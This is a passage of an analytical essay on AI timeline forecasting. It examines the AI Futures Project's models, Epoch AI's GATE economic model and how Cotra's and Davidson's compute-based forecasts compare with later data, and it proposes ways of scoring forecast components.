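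A test of the theory compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so the differences between them should come from compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. That is a good fit, but two families are a small sample, and the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

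The dates are already outdated because they start from a doubling time of seven months, whereas Tadepalli reports doublings of four to seven months. More fundamentally, the slowdown model assumes that only compute for experiments limits research. This rules out what METR found at Anthropic, where progress roughly doubled for reasons other than faster growth in training compute. If AI labour can partly replace experiments, a compute slowdown would still cause some delay, but less than these figures suggest.

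### From two models to one

The AI Futures Project's work is an unusually clear example of what happens when forecasters change the links in a model. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, rested on two separate models. A timelines model predicted when AI would become a superhuman coder, and a takeoff model predicted how long it would then take to reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at almost every mental task. For each step of the takeoff, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need alone, then shortened that time according to how much AI would speed up the work.

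The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. Much of it concerned the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before and the first takes six months, the horizon becomes infinite after five years, whether it starts at a minute or a day. *The practical value of flawed models* largely agreed with titotal and described an earlier trial of the code with the probability of such growth set to about zero. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, released an improved version of the timelines model in June 2025, but *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) judged that most of the objections still applied.

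The forecasters replied that they had published the least bad model they knew of. It showed where their dates came from, and others could criticise it or build on it. They also defended the curve by arguing that if AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must at some point become infinite, which never happens under steady exponential growth. That is a fair argument for some upward bend, but it doesn't establish when the bend should start.

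In December 2025 the group replaced both models with the AI Futures Model, which uses the same formulas from the present day to superintelligence. It has three stages:

1. AI automates coding. The stage ends with an Automated Coder, which can replace a project's entire coding staff.
2. AI automates research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The stage ends with an AI that matches the best human researcher.
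3. AI improves itself without needing human researchers, until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

One advantage of joining the models is that they can share uncertain inputs. If AI turns out to be very helpful to researchers, the Automated Coder arrives early and the later stages also go quickly. In 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those where superhuman coding arrives in 2027, research taste alone speeds up progress at least as sharply as the old takeoff model assumed. Separate models would not have captured this connection. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, isn't sure the connection is right, because a late arrival would leave more time for chips to accumulate, which might make takeoff extremely fast.

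Switching to the new model made the forecast date for superhuman coding three to five years later, depending on which version of the old curve is used for comparison. The forecasters broke down the five-year figure as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Research needs compute for experiments | 1 year |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
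| Other estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

The first change partly corrected a mistake in the old model, which implied that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, as though ideas never became harder to find. A programming error also made the model overstate how much AI helped in the early years. About three of the five years came from changing how the components affect each other, and only two from new estimates of the components. A better panel for each part of the old model would not have removed those three years.

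The new model also forecasts a slower takeoff. In the old model, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's central case, each would take 1.2 times as long if only research taste improved. Ten doublings would then take 26 times as long as the first, compared with 3.2 times under the old assumption. The full model forecasts a faster takeoff than this comparison suggests, since compute and coding also improve.

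METR's time horizons and past growth in compute and staff come from data, but some of the model's most influential settings are the forecasters' guesses. Nobody has measured what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. The forecasters estimated how quickly AI gains research taste from how fast it had passed through the human range at other skills, and they had to guess how much more the best researchers get out of each experiment than typical researchers do. Replacing faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons with exponential growth was enough to delay Kokotajlo's modelled date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

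The group has revised its forecasts twice since then. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward only slightly but changed how the model calculates them, adding two alternatives to time horizons, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

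Kokotajlo puts coding uplift at 2 now and 20 for an Automated Coder, with the part above 1 doubling every five months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The starting value of 2 is a compromise between the figure of about 4 that Anthropic's staff reported and the range of 1.04 to 1.2 from a METR study, which METR thought too low. Starting from 4 would shorten the wait to 13 months, and starting from 1.2 would lengthen it to 33.

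All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters took as some evidence that their results are robust. The evidence would be stronger if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The forecasters say that, with one exception, they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but concede that they may have unconsciously favoured the dates they already believed. The same update made very fast takeoffs less likely by requiring developers to train a new model before they can benefit from better software. Cotra, by contrast, thinks that a naive reading of METR's finding implies much shorter timelines than the group has projected.

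## Joining AI progress to a model of the economy

The feedback loops described so far run mainly through AI research, but a larger one runs through the whole economy, because automation raises output and people can spend part of the extra output on more AI. Epoch AI released *GATE* in March 2025 to simulate this loop. GATE is an integrated assessment model, like the climate models used to estimate the social cost of carbon, and it has separate modules for AI development, automation and the world economy.

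### From money to effective compute

The first module converts spending into effective compute:

C = Q × S.

*Q* is the amount of computation that the world's AI chips can do in a year, and *S* is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025. Each year the stock of chips changes by

(chip purchases × H) − 0.3 × Q,

where *H* is the FLOP per year that a dollar of chips provides. The 0.3 reflects the 30% of chips that fail each year.

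Research spending improves both *H* and *S*, according to the same formula:

growth rate = θ × (current efficiency)^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ.

A positive φ means improvements get harder to find. The default for λ is 0.14, so doubling research spending speeds up progress by only about 10%. Chip progress also slows to zero as efficiency approaches 100,000 times its 2025 level, and software progress slows to zero as efficiency approaches 10,000 times its 2025 level.

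Buying chips in a hurry costs extra, partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build. If *x* is the year's purchases as a fraction of the existing stock, the cost rises by a factor of

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8x.

Increasing the stock of chips by 10% in a year therefore costs 1.3 times the normal price, increasing it by 50% costs 3.75 times, and doubling it costs 10 times.

### From compute to automated tasks

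GATE ranks all economically useful tasks, physical and mental, from the easiest for AI to the hardest. The effective compute in the largest training run determines how far along the ranking AI can go. At the default settings,

share of tasks = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀(training compute) − 30.6) ÷ 5.9.

AI can do 10% of tasks with up to 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP of effective compute, and all of them with 10³⁶·⁵ or more. Between those points, each order of magnitude adds about 15 percentage points. An AI model can also use more compute while it runs, for example by reasoning for longer, which can substitute for up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. The share of tasks AI can do therefore starts to rise once the largest training run has about 230 times as much effective compute as the largest at the start of 2025.

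The remaining effective compute runs AI systems. Epoch AI counts these as "digital workers", each doing as much of a task as one person. Each task has a position *i*, from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), and a digital worker needs at least 10^(15 + 9i) FLOP a year to do it. The low end, 10^15, comes from early character-recognition software. The high end, 10^24, is Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation, multiplied by 10 to 100.

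### From automation to output

The third module is a fairly standard growth model in which world output is

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35.

*K* is capital other than AI chips, *A* is the general level of technology, which stays constant, and *T* is labour by people and AI together. *T* combines the workers on each task, *T*ᵢ, as follows:

T = (average of Tᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65.

When ρ is negative, a shortage of workers on one task limits the benefit of having plenty on the others. Economists call the resulting drag on growth a Baumol effect.

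Suppose AI provides practically unlimited labour for a share *f* of tasks, and the people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks. Under the formula, *T* is then (1 − f)^(−2.54) times its level without AI, or 2.5 times for 30% of tasks and 5.8 times for half. If the displaced people cannot move, the figures are 1.7 and 2.9.

Finally, an imaginary planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. The planner knows the future and maximises a household's total wellbeing, discounted at 5% a year. Consumption *c* produces wellbeing of

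(c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η), with η = 1.45,

so each doubling of consumption reduces the value of another dollar by about 63%. This limits how much the planner will sacrifice now for a much richer future.

### One dollar around the loop

Suppose the planner spends a dollar on chips at 2025 prices, in a year when purchases equal half the existing stock.

1. Because of the rush, the dollar buys only 27 cents' worth of chips. These do about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a year.
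2. A year later, 30% of the chips have failed, but software is about 70% more efficient. The survivors provide 1.2 times as much effective compute as the full set did at first.
3. At first the chips can run about 270 digital workers on the easiest task. A task 30% of the way along the ranking would get about half a worker, once training had made it possible, and the hardest task less than a millionth of one.
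4. More workers on a task that AI already does in abundance add almost nothing to output. The dollar does more good if it goes into training and helps to automate a new task, because people can then move to tasks where labour is still scarce.
5. The planner reinvests part of any extra output. Better chips and software mean that the next dollar buys more digital workers.

### Where the important settings came from

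According to Epoch AI, four settings matter most: the compute needed to automate everything, the range over which automation rises, the returns to hardware research, and the returns to software research. The table also lists two others that affect the speed of growth.

| Setting | Default | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute to automate every task | 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP | Cotra's biological anchors |
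| Share of the gap to full automation over which automation rises | 55% | Judgement, from compute trends and studies of which jobs AI could affect |
| Returns to hardware research | 5.2 | Davidson, from graphics chip data for 2006 to 2022 |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | Studies of several kinds of software |
| Substitution between tasks, ρ | −0.65 | Middle of a range of published estimates for whole economies |
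| Tasks already automated | 10% | Computing's share of world output, and a study of automation from 1987 to 2017 |

Epoch AI took most of these numbers from other researchers, and some mean something different in GATE. Cotra's requirement assumed 2020 algorithms, but GATE measures effective compute by 2025 standards. At GATE's rate of software progress, algorithms become 14 times as efficient over those five years. GATE's default requirement is also about 100 times the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. The rapid growth GATE projects therefore doesn't depend on a low compute requirement.

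The figures for returns to software research have a more serious problem. The documentation gives a return of 1.25, above the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress, but the values of λ and φ in the *GATE* paper, 0.14 and 0.32, imply a return of only 0.44, below the threshold. The paper calculated φ from the effect of extra researchers, then used a λ for the effect of extra money, even though research increases less than proportionally with spending. Specifying in the interface whether returns were per dollar or per researcher would have exposed the mismatch.

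### Investment and growth in the simulations

With the default settings, the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output, and the economy grows by 23% in 2027. Epoch AI considers that growth rate extremely unlikely. The investment is worthwhile in the model because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would shift much of that income to AI. Growth exceeds 30% a year, a common definition of explosive growth, once AI can do roughly 50% to 70% of tasks.

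Epoch AI tested three optional limits on this growth:

- **Research spillovers.** AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less in it. This barely changes total AI investment in 2025.
- **Investor uncertainty.** Investors see a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together with spillovers, this cuts initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%.
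- **No labour reallocation.** People whose tasks AI takes over never move to other work, which makes the remaining tasks a tighter bottleneck.

With all three limits active, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the peak rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century. It becomes explosive around full automation. Epoch AI had expected the limits to matter more. It concluded that people should not be highly confident either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

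That conclusion is sensible, but the tests are narrower than they sound. In the uncertainty test, investors doubt that full automation is possible, yet it always turns out to be possible. None of the three limits delays the use of AI once it can do a task cheaply enough.

Epoch AI warns that GATE is likely to predict poorly near and after full automation. Once AI can do every existing task, the planner stops training new models, because GATE includes only tasks that people can do. In reality, better AI might still be very valuable. Investment at the start of a simulation also doesn't match actual investment, because the planner immediately chooses the best level. GATE leaves out shortages of training data and the robots needed for physical work, which probably makes growth too fast. It also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which makes growth too slow.

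The software also gives unreliable answers for some settings. It has to set five shares of output and compute for each of 160 years, or 800 numbers in total, and it searches for the best combination by making many small improvements. An Epoch AI researcher later described the method as "clunky" and counted more than forty parameters in the model.

### What economists said about it

Epoch AI published a review by the economist Ben Golub, who called GATE "an impressive achievement" and recommended it for an economics journal. Golub particularly liked that it distinguishes software improvements, which help every existing chip, from hardware improvements, which help only new ones. Golub knew of no earlier economic model that made this distinction.

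Golub's main concern was that ρ is fixed. AI that handles routine work may make experienced staff more valuable at first and later replace them, so one constant cannot describe both periods. *GATE* acknowledges that the real relationship is more complex and changes over time. In later simulations, Epoch AI usually still found a large acceleration with much stronger bottlenecks. This result answers the concern that ρ makes bottlenecks too weak, but it doesn't address Golub's concern that ρ may change.

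Golub also wanted to see the effects of taxes and subsidies, and doubted that AI research is necessarily underfunded, since companies don't bear all the risks they create. Epoch AI uses a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. The model can already represent underinvestment, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the case for more investment must be weighed against AI's harms. Epoch AI also left out new kinds of work for people, because including them would complicate the calculations and labour markets were not GATE's main focus.

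Golub also asked about the cost of running AI. Larger models usually cost more per unit of text, but in GATE more training makes difficult tasks cheaper to run because, according to the paper, a model with too little training needs far more computation to complete them. Golub wanted that relationship quantified.

Two other economists, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, were more critical in their podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). Each put the chance of 20% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. They objected that GATE uses the same ρ for every pair of tasks, including trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Benzell argued that a few tasks with no good substitute could hold back the whole economy, even if most tasks are easy to replace. Epoch AI accepts that this part of the model is simplified and plans to add more complex relationships between tasks.

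They found the link between compute and automation even harder to defend. When Fradkin lowered the range setting from 55% to 40%, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings the website allowed and still got 10% growth in 2030. Epoch AI admits that it has only weak evidence for this setting and notes that the model could use any other curve.

During development, Benzell also suggested letting users set a fixed saving rate. Automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it, and governments can change national saving by borrowing. Epoch AI kept the planner, which it considers a useful benchmark, so the saving rate still comes from the wellbeing formula.

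Some AI researchers think GATE is too conservative, because they expect AI to improve its own software very rapidly without waiting for the economy to grow. Epoch AI agrees that GATE cannot realistically represent this, because such rapid software progress would require the simulated economy to grow more than tenfold in a year. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model, thought it improved on earlier work in modeling the feedback loop in which revenue from AI pays for more chip factories.

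The reviewers mostly commented on a finished model. Golub left most of the suggested changes for later work, and none of the reviewers supplied a probability distribution for ρ or for the speed of adoption, as a NUREG-1150 panel would have done. Benzell's advice came early enough to change the design, but Epoch AI didn't have to follow it. The closest thing to specialist input came from a team member, Andrei Potlogea, an economics lecturer at the University of Edinburgh, who refined the economic module.

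### Why other economists expect so much less

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists who assumed that AI would outperform people at most tasks by 2030 still expected the US economy to grow by only 3.5% a year around 2050. GATE covers the whole world, but geography cannot explain much of the difference between its forecast and theirs. The main reason seems to be different assumptions about how soon employers will use AI's capabilities.

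In GATE, "automated" means that AI is able to do a task, and the planner uses it as soon as that is worth the computing cost. The survey's economists could agree that AI has this ability and still expect hospitals or builders to take decades to adopt it. Suppose, using GATE's formula, that the share of tasks AI does in practice rises from 10% to 30%, AI labour for those tasks is practically unlimited, and capital grows in step with labour. Output then rises by a factor of 1.9 however long the change takes, so faster adoption means much higher annual growth during the change.

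| Years to go from 10% to 30% | Added growth a year |
|---|---|
| 3 | 24% |
| 10 | 6.6% |
| 25 | 2.6% |

The economists forecast that annual output growth in 2050 would be 1.5 percentage points higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. An extra 1.5 points every year for 25 years would make output 45% larger. In GATE's formula, that corresponds to AI's share of tasks rising from 10% to only about 22%. An economist who accepts both this forecast and the formula would have to expect very slow adoption of AI, even though the rapid scenario assumes it is better than people at most tasks.

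Bottlenecks are another possible explanation, but they would have to be stronger than those in GATE. Even if the economy needed every task in fixed proportions, raising AI's share of tasks from 10% to 50% would let output grow 1.8-fold, provided displaced people could move to the remaining tasks and capital kept pace. If people couldn't move, there would be no gain. Economists who expect little growth may therefore have in mind a few tasks that neither AI nor retrained workers can do, or resources in fixed supply, such as land. GATE has an optional setting for such resources, but its default is zero.

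The two approaches also differ on investment. GATE assumes a planner who knows that automation will pay off and spends trillions of dollars on it in advance. Real investors have to guess, and each company captures only part of the benefit. But economists asked for a growth rate may not have worked through what happens if profits from AI are reinvested in more AI year after year.

Official statistics could also miss some of the growth. In *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), Juniewicz, Carey and colleagues at Epoch AI estimate that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they omit most of the income that the chip company Nvidia generates there. The gap could reach two points by 2028, more than the economists' estimate of the difference in growth between slow and rapid AI progress in 2050.

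GATE would probably benefit most from an adoption component between its automation and economic modules. A panel of economists and managers could estimate how much work employers would actually give AI each year, out of all the work it can do. The planner would also need this estimate, because slower adoption would delay the benefits of AI and so reduce investment in it today, which would slow AI progress. At a 5% discount rate, a benefit that arrives ten years later counts for about 39% less.

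## Scoring each component afterwards

The organiser of an adoption panel could compare the panel's estimates each year with what employers had done. Someone who forecasts only a date for transformative AI, such as 2050, can't learn much from the first few years, and if the date turns out wrong, it is hard to tell which belief was at fault. A modular forecast includes quantities that people can measure within a year or two, so forecasters can find the part that failed and correct it.

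### Five years of data on Cotra's and Davidson's inputs

In 2025, John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data on recent trends. Scott Alexander's 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten extended the comparison to Cotra's model. Spending and compute per dollar had grown at rates fairly close to both forecasts, but algorithmic progress, the input Cotra said she had studied least, was much faster. Cotra and Davidson expected about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure was about 200%, or a tripling each year.

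Physical compute grew about 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute grew by 3.6 × 3.0, or about 10.8-fold. Crox used a slightly higher figure for physical compute and got 12-fold. At that rate, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude closes in about 11 years, so a forecaster starting from GPT-3 in 2020 would have forecast 2031 instead of 2050.

Crox says the original models assumed that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, while Alexander says 3.6-fold. Crox's figure is easier to reconstruct. In Davidson's original settings, spending on training compute grows about 1.9-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about 1.24-fold, which together give 2.4-fold growth before counting any improvement in chips. A rate of 2.5 also reproduces Cotra's date, since 12 orders of magnitude then take 30 years, compared with 22 at a rate of 3.6. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of physical compute,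 so one of his two uses of the figure may be a mistake.

The choice affects how much of the error is attributed to algorithms. In the table, inputs are corrected one at a time, and both versions of the original forecast are assumed to have had algorithms improving 1.3-fold a year.

| Years to close 12 orders of magnitude | Original growth 2.5-fold | Original growth 3.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 30 | 22 |
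| Only physical compute corrected | 18 | 18 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 16 | 13 |
| Both corrected | 12 | 12 |
| Algorithms' share of the error in log growth | 57% | 76% |

Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. That is true in the right-hand column but less so in the left, where the correction still leaves a four-year gap. Algorithmic progress was the largest single error in both columns.

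Some of the remaining error probably comes from the length of training runs, which both models left out. Because a missing component has no forecast to score, an organiser would notice it only by multiplying the spending and price forecasts and comparing the result with a separate measurement of physical compute.

### The evidence on algorithms in 2020

Cotra's main source, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), contained evidence for a higher figure. She used its image recognition trend, in which efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. The paper also covers machine translation, where efficiency doubled every four to six months, or grew four- to eightfold a year. The threefold rate that Epoch AI later reported lies between the two.

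They also thought their image figure was probably too low for the most advanced AI, because it counts only the reductions in compute after a system first reaches a level of performance and leaves out the inventions that made that level possible. They guessed that scaling up an earlier game-playing program to match AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute.

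Cotra adjusted the image figure the other way, which was more reasonable at the time than it looks now. The translation results came from two comparisons covering three years at most, and both ended with the Transformer, an unusually successful invention. Hernandez and Brown had also found nearly the same doubling time at two levels of image accuracy, so there was little sign that the rate depended on difficulty. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

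A specialist in language models might have given more weight to translation. A range would also have helped, because Cotra's single number doesn't show whether she would have found threefold growth surprising or only a little high. She also had a colleague's summary of an older study of six fields, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 13 to 36 months, meaning that efficiency grew 1.3- to 1.9-fold a year. A range drawn from that study alone would still have missed 3.0, but one that included translation would have contained it.

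### What moved Davidson's date

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 for AGI when Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers. Crox's own breakdown shows that getting this date also took a change to the compute requirement.

| Version of Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
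| Both changes | late 2028 |
| Average of Crox's three scenarios | 2030 |

The scenarios range from 2026 to 2035. In two of them, the growth of compute and algorithms slows, which is why the scenarios' average is later than the date from the two changes alone.

The second change relied much more on judgement than the first. Crox estimated that late-2024 AI systems could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and thought anything from 1% to 10% plausible. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% takes about six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Counting up from the 2024 systems lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² FLOP. In Crox's conservative scenario, where those systems can do 1% of the tasks and reaching 100% takes eight orders of magnitude, the requirement is 10³⁵ FLOP.

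The two changes together bring the date forward by about 11 years. The growth rates account for about five of those years if Crox changes them first, and about three if the requirement changes first. So the requirement, which nobody can measure, accounts for at least half of the improvement. Alexander notes that 2030 fits the current mood among forecasters, but agreement with other forecasts doesn't measure accuracy.

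Time tests the compute requirement a little, because each year without transformative AI is evidence against the lowest values. At 10.8-fold growth a year from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP, effective compute passed 10²⁸, the median of Cotra's human lifetime anchor, in about 2025. That anchor had a weight of only 5%. Effective compute would not reach 10³¹, the median of the short-horizon anchor, until about 2028, so most of her distribution is still untested.

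Alexander treats METR's time horizons as ruling out the short-horizon anchor, since AI can already do tasks that take people much longer than a few seconds. That doesn't follow, because Cotra's horizon describes training, not the length of the tasks a model can do. A model trained on short horizons might still learn to do long tasks.

### Errors that cancel out

Outsiders usually estimate algorithmic progress as the part of AI's improvement that physical compute doesn't explain. They observe how much AI has improved, convert the improvement into effective compute, and divide by their estimate of physical compute. If their estimate of physical compute is too high, their estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low by the same factor, and the product of the two will still be right.

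Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave outsiders a reason to worry about this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude, the company's AI, have typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN notes that this includes the later stages of training. Someone replied that the largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

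Suppose effective compute did grow 10.8-fold a year, but physical compute grew only 2.0-fold. Algorithms must then have improved 5.4-fold a year (10.8 ÷ 2.0).

| | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to close 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.8 | 11.6 |
| Supposed truth | 2.0 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 11.6 |
| Only compute corrected | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 15.4 |

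If a hardware panel replaced 3.6 with the correct 2.0, the combined forecast would become almost four years less accurate. Replacing one component of a forecast and keeping the rest is safe only if nobody used the old value to estimate the others.

The original errors cancel only while both trends continue. If physical compute stopped growing, algorithms improving threefold a year, as originally estimated, would take 25 years to close the gap. At the true rate of 5.4-fold a year, they would take 16 years, even before allowing for the effect of compute on research. A forecast can therefore be accurate for years and fail as soon as the trend in one component changes.

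The 5.4 is close to the estimate of roughly sixfold algorithmic gains that Ho and colleagues published in December 2025, but this shouldn't count as confirmation, because the 2.0 is invented. Kaplan's statement was also about the level of compute, not its growth. If outsiders had overestimated the compute of every Claude model by the same factor, their growth rate would still be correct. For true growth of 2.0 to look like 3.6, the overestimate would have to become 1.8 times larger every year, or nearly six times larger over three years.

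Kaplan's remark that algorithms have dominated is more informative. With 3.6 and 3.0, algorithms supply 46% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale, so they don't dominate. With 2.0 and 5.4, they supply 71%. But Anthropic may not be typical. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data.

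### Dividing the credit between linked components

Even a correct figure for algorithmic progress doesn't show what caused the progress. In Davidson's model, efficiency grows with research inputs raised to a power, originally 1.25. To get threefold yearly growth in efficiency, Crox kept that power and had inputs grow 2.4-fold a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3.0). With Davidson's original input growth of about 1.18-fold, the power would have needed to be 6.6. Both versions match the measured rate, but the second implies a much stronger feedback loop once AI does the research. An organiser has to measure research inputs as well as results to choose between them.

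The measured gain also depends on the scale of the comparison, because some algorithms work better at larger scale. Davidson gives an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. If the company used the new algorithms with 10²⁵ FLOP, the old ones would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, and the gain would be 2.5-fold.

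The second figure is the right one for a future in which AI improves algorithms while compute stays fixed. Davidson thinks the difference is small in practice, because companies probably measure progress every few months and compute grows little in between. But a small difference can matter near a threshold, and in Davidson's model progress accelerates by itself only if the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs, both in logs, is above 1. If research inputs tripled over the same year, this ratio would be 1.1 with the first measurement and 0.83 with the second.

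The same difficulty affects METR's finding that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

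Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the company's records could show whether the inference is right. Anthropic has started to publish some of the data an outside scorer would need. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures for how the company divides its compute and how much of its AI research is done by AI.

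### Two remarks that dated quickly

Alexander wrote in early 2026 that AI was about to manage tasks that take people a day. METR reported in November that public models could complete, half the time, tasks that take people up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, and that this time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a month of full-time work in less than ten months. The tasks have checkable answers, so the figure is weaker evidence about work that is hard to grade.

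He also wrote that AI's improvement of itself had "barely begun to have effects". Even if Tadepalli is right to reduce AI's share, METR's evidence from Anthropic has made that remark out of date. His explanation of Cotra's error still holds, because the data that exposed her error predate the acceleration METR measured, which came after October 2025.

Progress had sped up once before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% increase in the growth of its capability index to April 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. A forecast of average progress could therefore look too high or too low depending on the two years used to score it.

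### A procedure for scoring

In their 2026 report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues call for outside researchers to replicate models like Cotra's and Davidson's, test how sensitive they are to each assumption, and compare their predictions with what happens. They also want "red teams" to look for ways the forecasts could fail, and a public record of the assumptions behind each model. For a forecast with specialist panels, a workable procedure would be:

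1. Before seeing any results, each panel records a probability distribution and a rule for resolving it. The rule names the data source, the period and the method of measurement.
2. The organiser scores each panel's forecast, then scores the combined forecast separately.
3. Where a panel gave a conditional forecast, the organiser scores the answer for the conditions that actually occurred.
4. An independent analyst puts the measured values into the model one at a time, in different orders, and then all together.
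5. When new evidence bears on two components, the panels responsible re-estimate them together.

The resolution rule needs more detail than most forecasters would expect, because measurement choices can change the result substantially. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition, but they would have found only a 30-fold gain if they had stopped training the older model nearly a third sooner, when it was already almost as accurate. Smoothing one training setting often changed their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Kaplan's article discusses another possible measure, a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training. That error is measured before reinforcement learning, so an algorithms panel scored on it would get no credit for foreseeing advances in that later stage.

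A question about capability should also resolve on a test that the developers neither own nor can prepare for. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI funded a mathematics benchmark and had access to most of its problems, and how Meta submitted a specially tuned model to a public leaderboard.

Log errors are convenient for quantities such as growth rates because they add up. If the original forecast was 1.9 for physical compute and 1.3 for algorithms, and the measured values were 3.6 and 3.0, the errors are 0.28 and 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, or 0.64 in total. If one of the forecasts had been too high instead, the errors would have partly cancelled in the total, so the organiser needs to score both the components and the total. Panels also need a score for their stated uncertainty, such as how often the true value falls within their 90% ranges.

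Conditional scoring avoids penalizing one panel for another's mistake. Suppose a hardware panel expects physical compute to grow 3.6-fold. An algorithms panel expects algorithms to improve threefold in that case, but 2.3-fold if compute only doubles. Compute then doubles and algorithms improve 2.3-fold. The algorithms panel was exactly right, but scoring only its threefold forecast would penalize it for the hardware panel's error.

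Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with standard wording, so that forecasters build a track record. They cite an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks at first. By the second year the machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters still underestimated it. This is slight evidence that specialists learn from being scored, though the researchers may instead have known more about the models then in development.

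A record like this would take years to build. Cotra and Davidson made nearly the same forecast for algorithms, so their two models provide only one test of that component. Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which chip companies adopted as a shared target. If investors read a spending forecast and act on it, the panel may score well partly because people believed the forecast.
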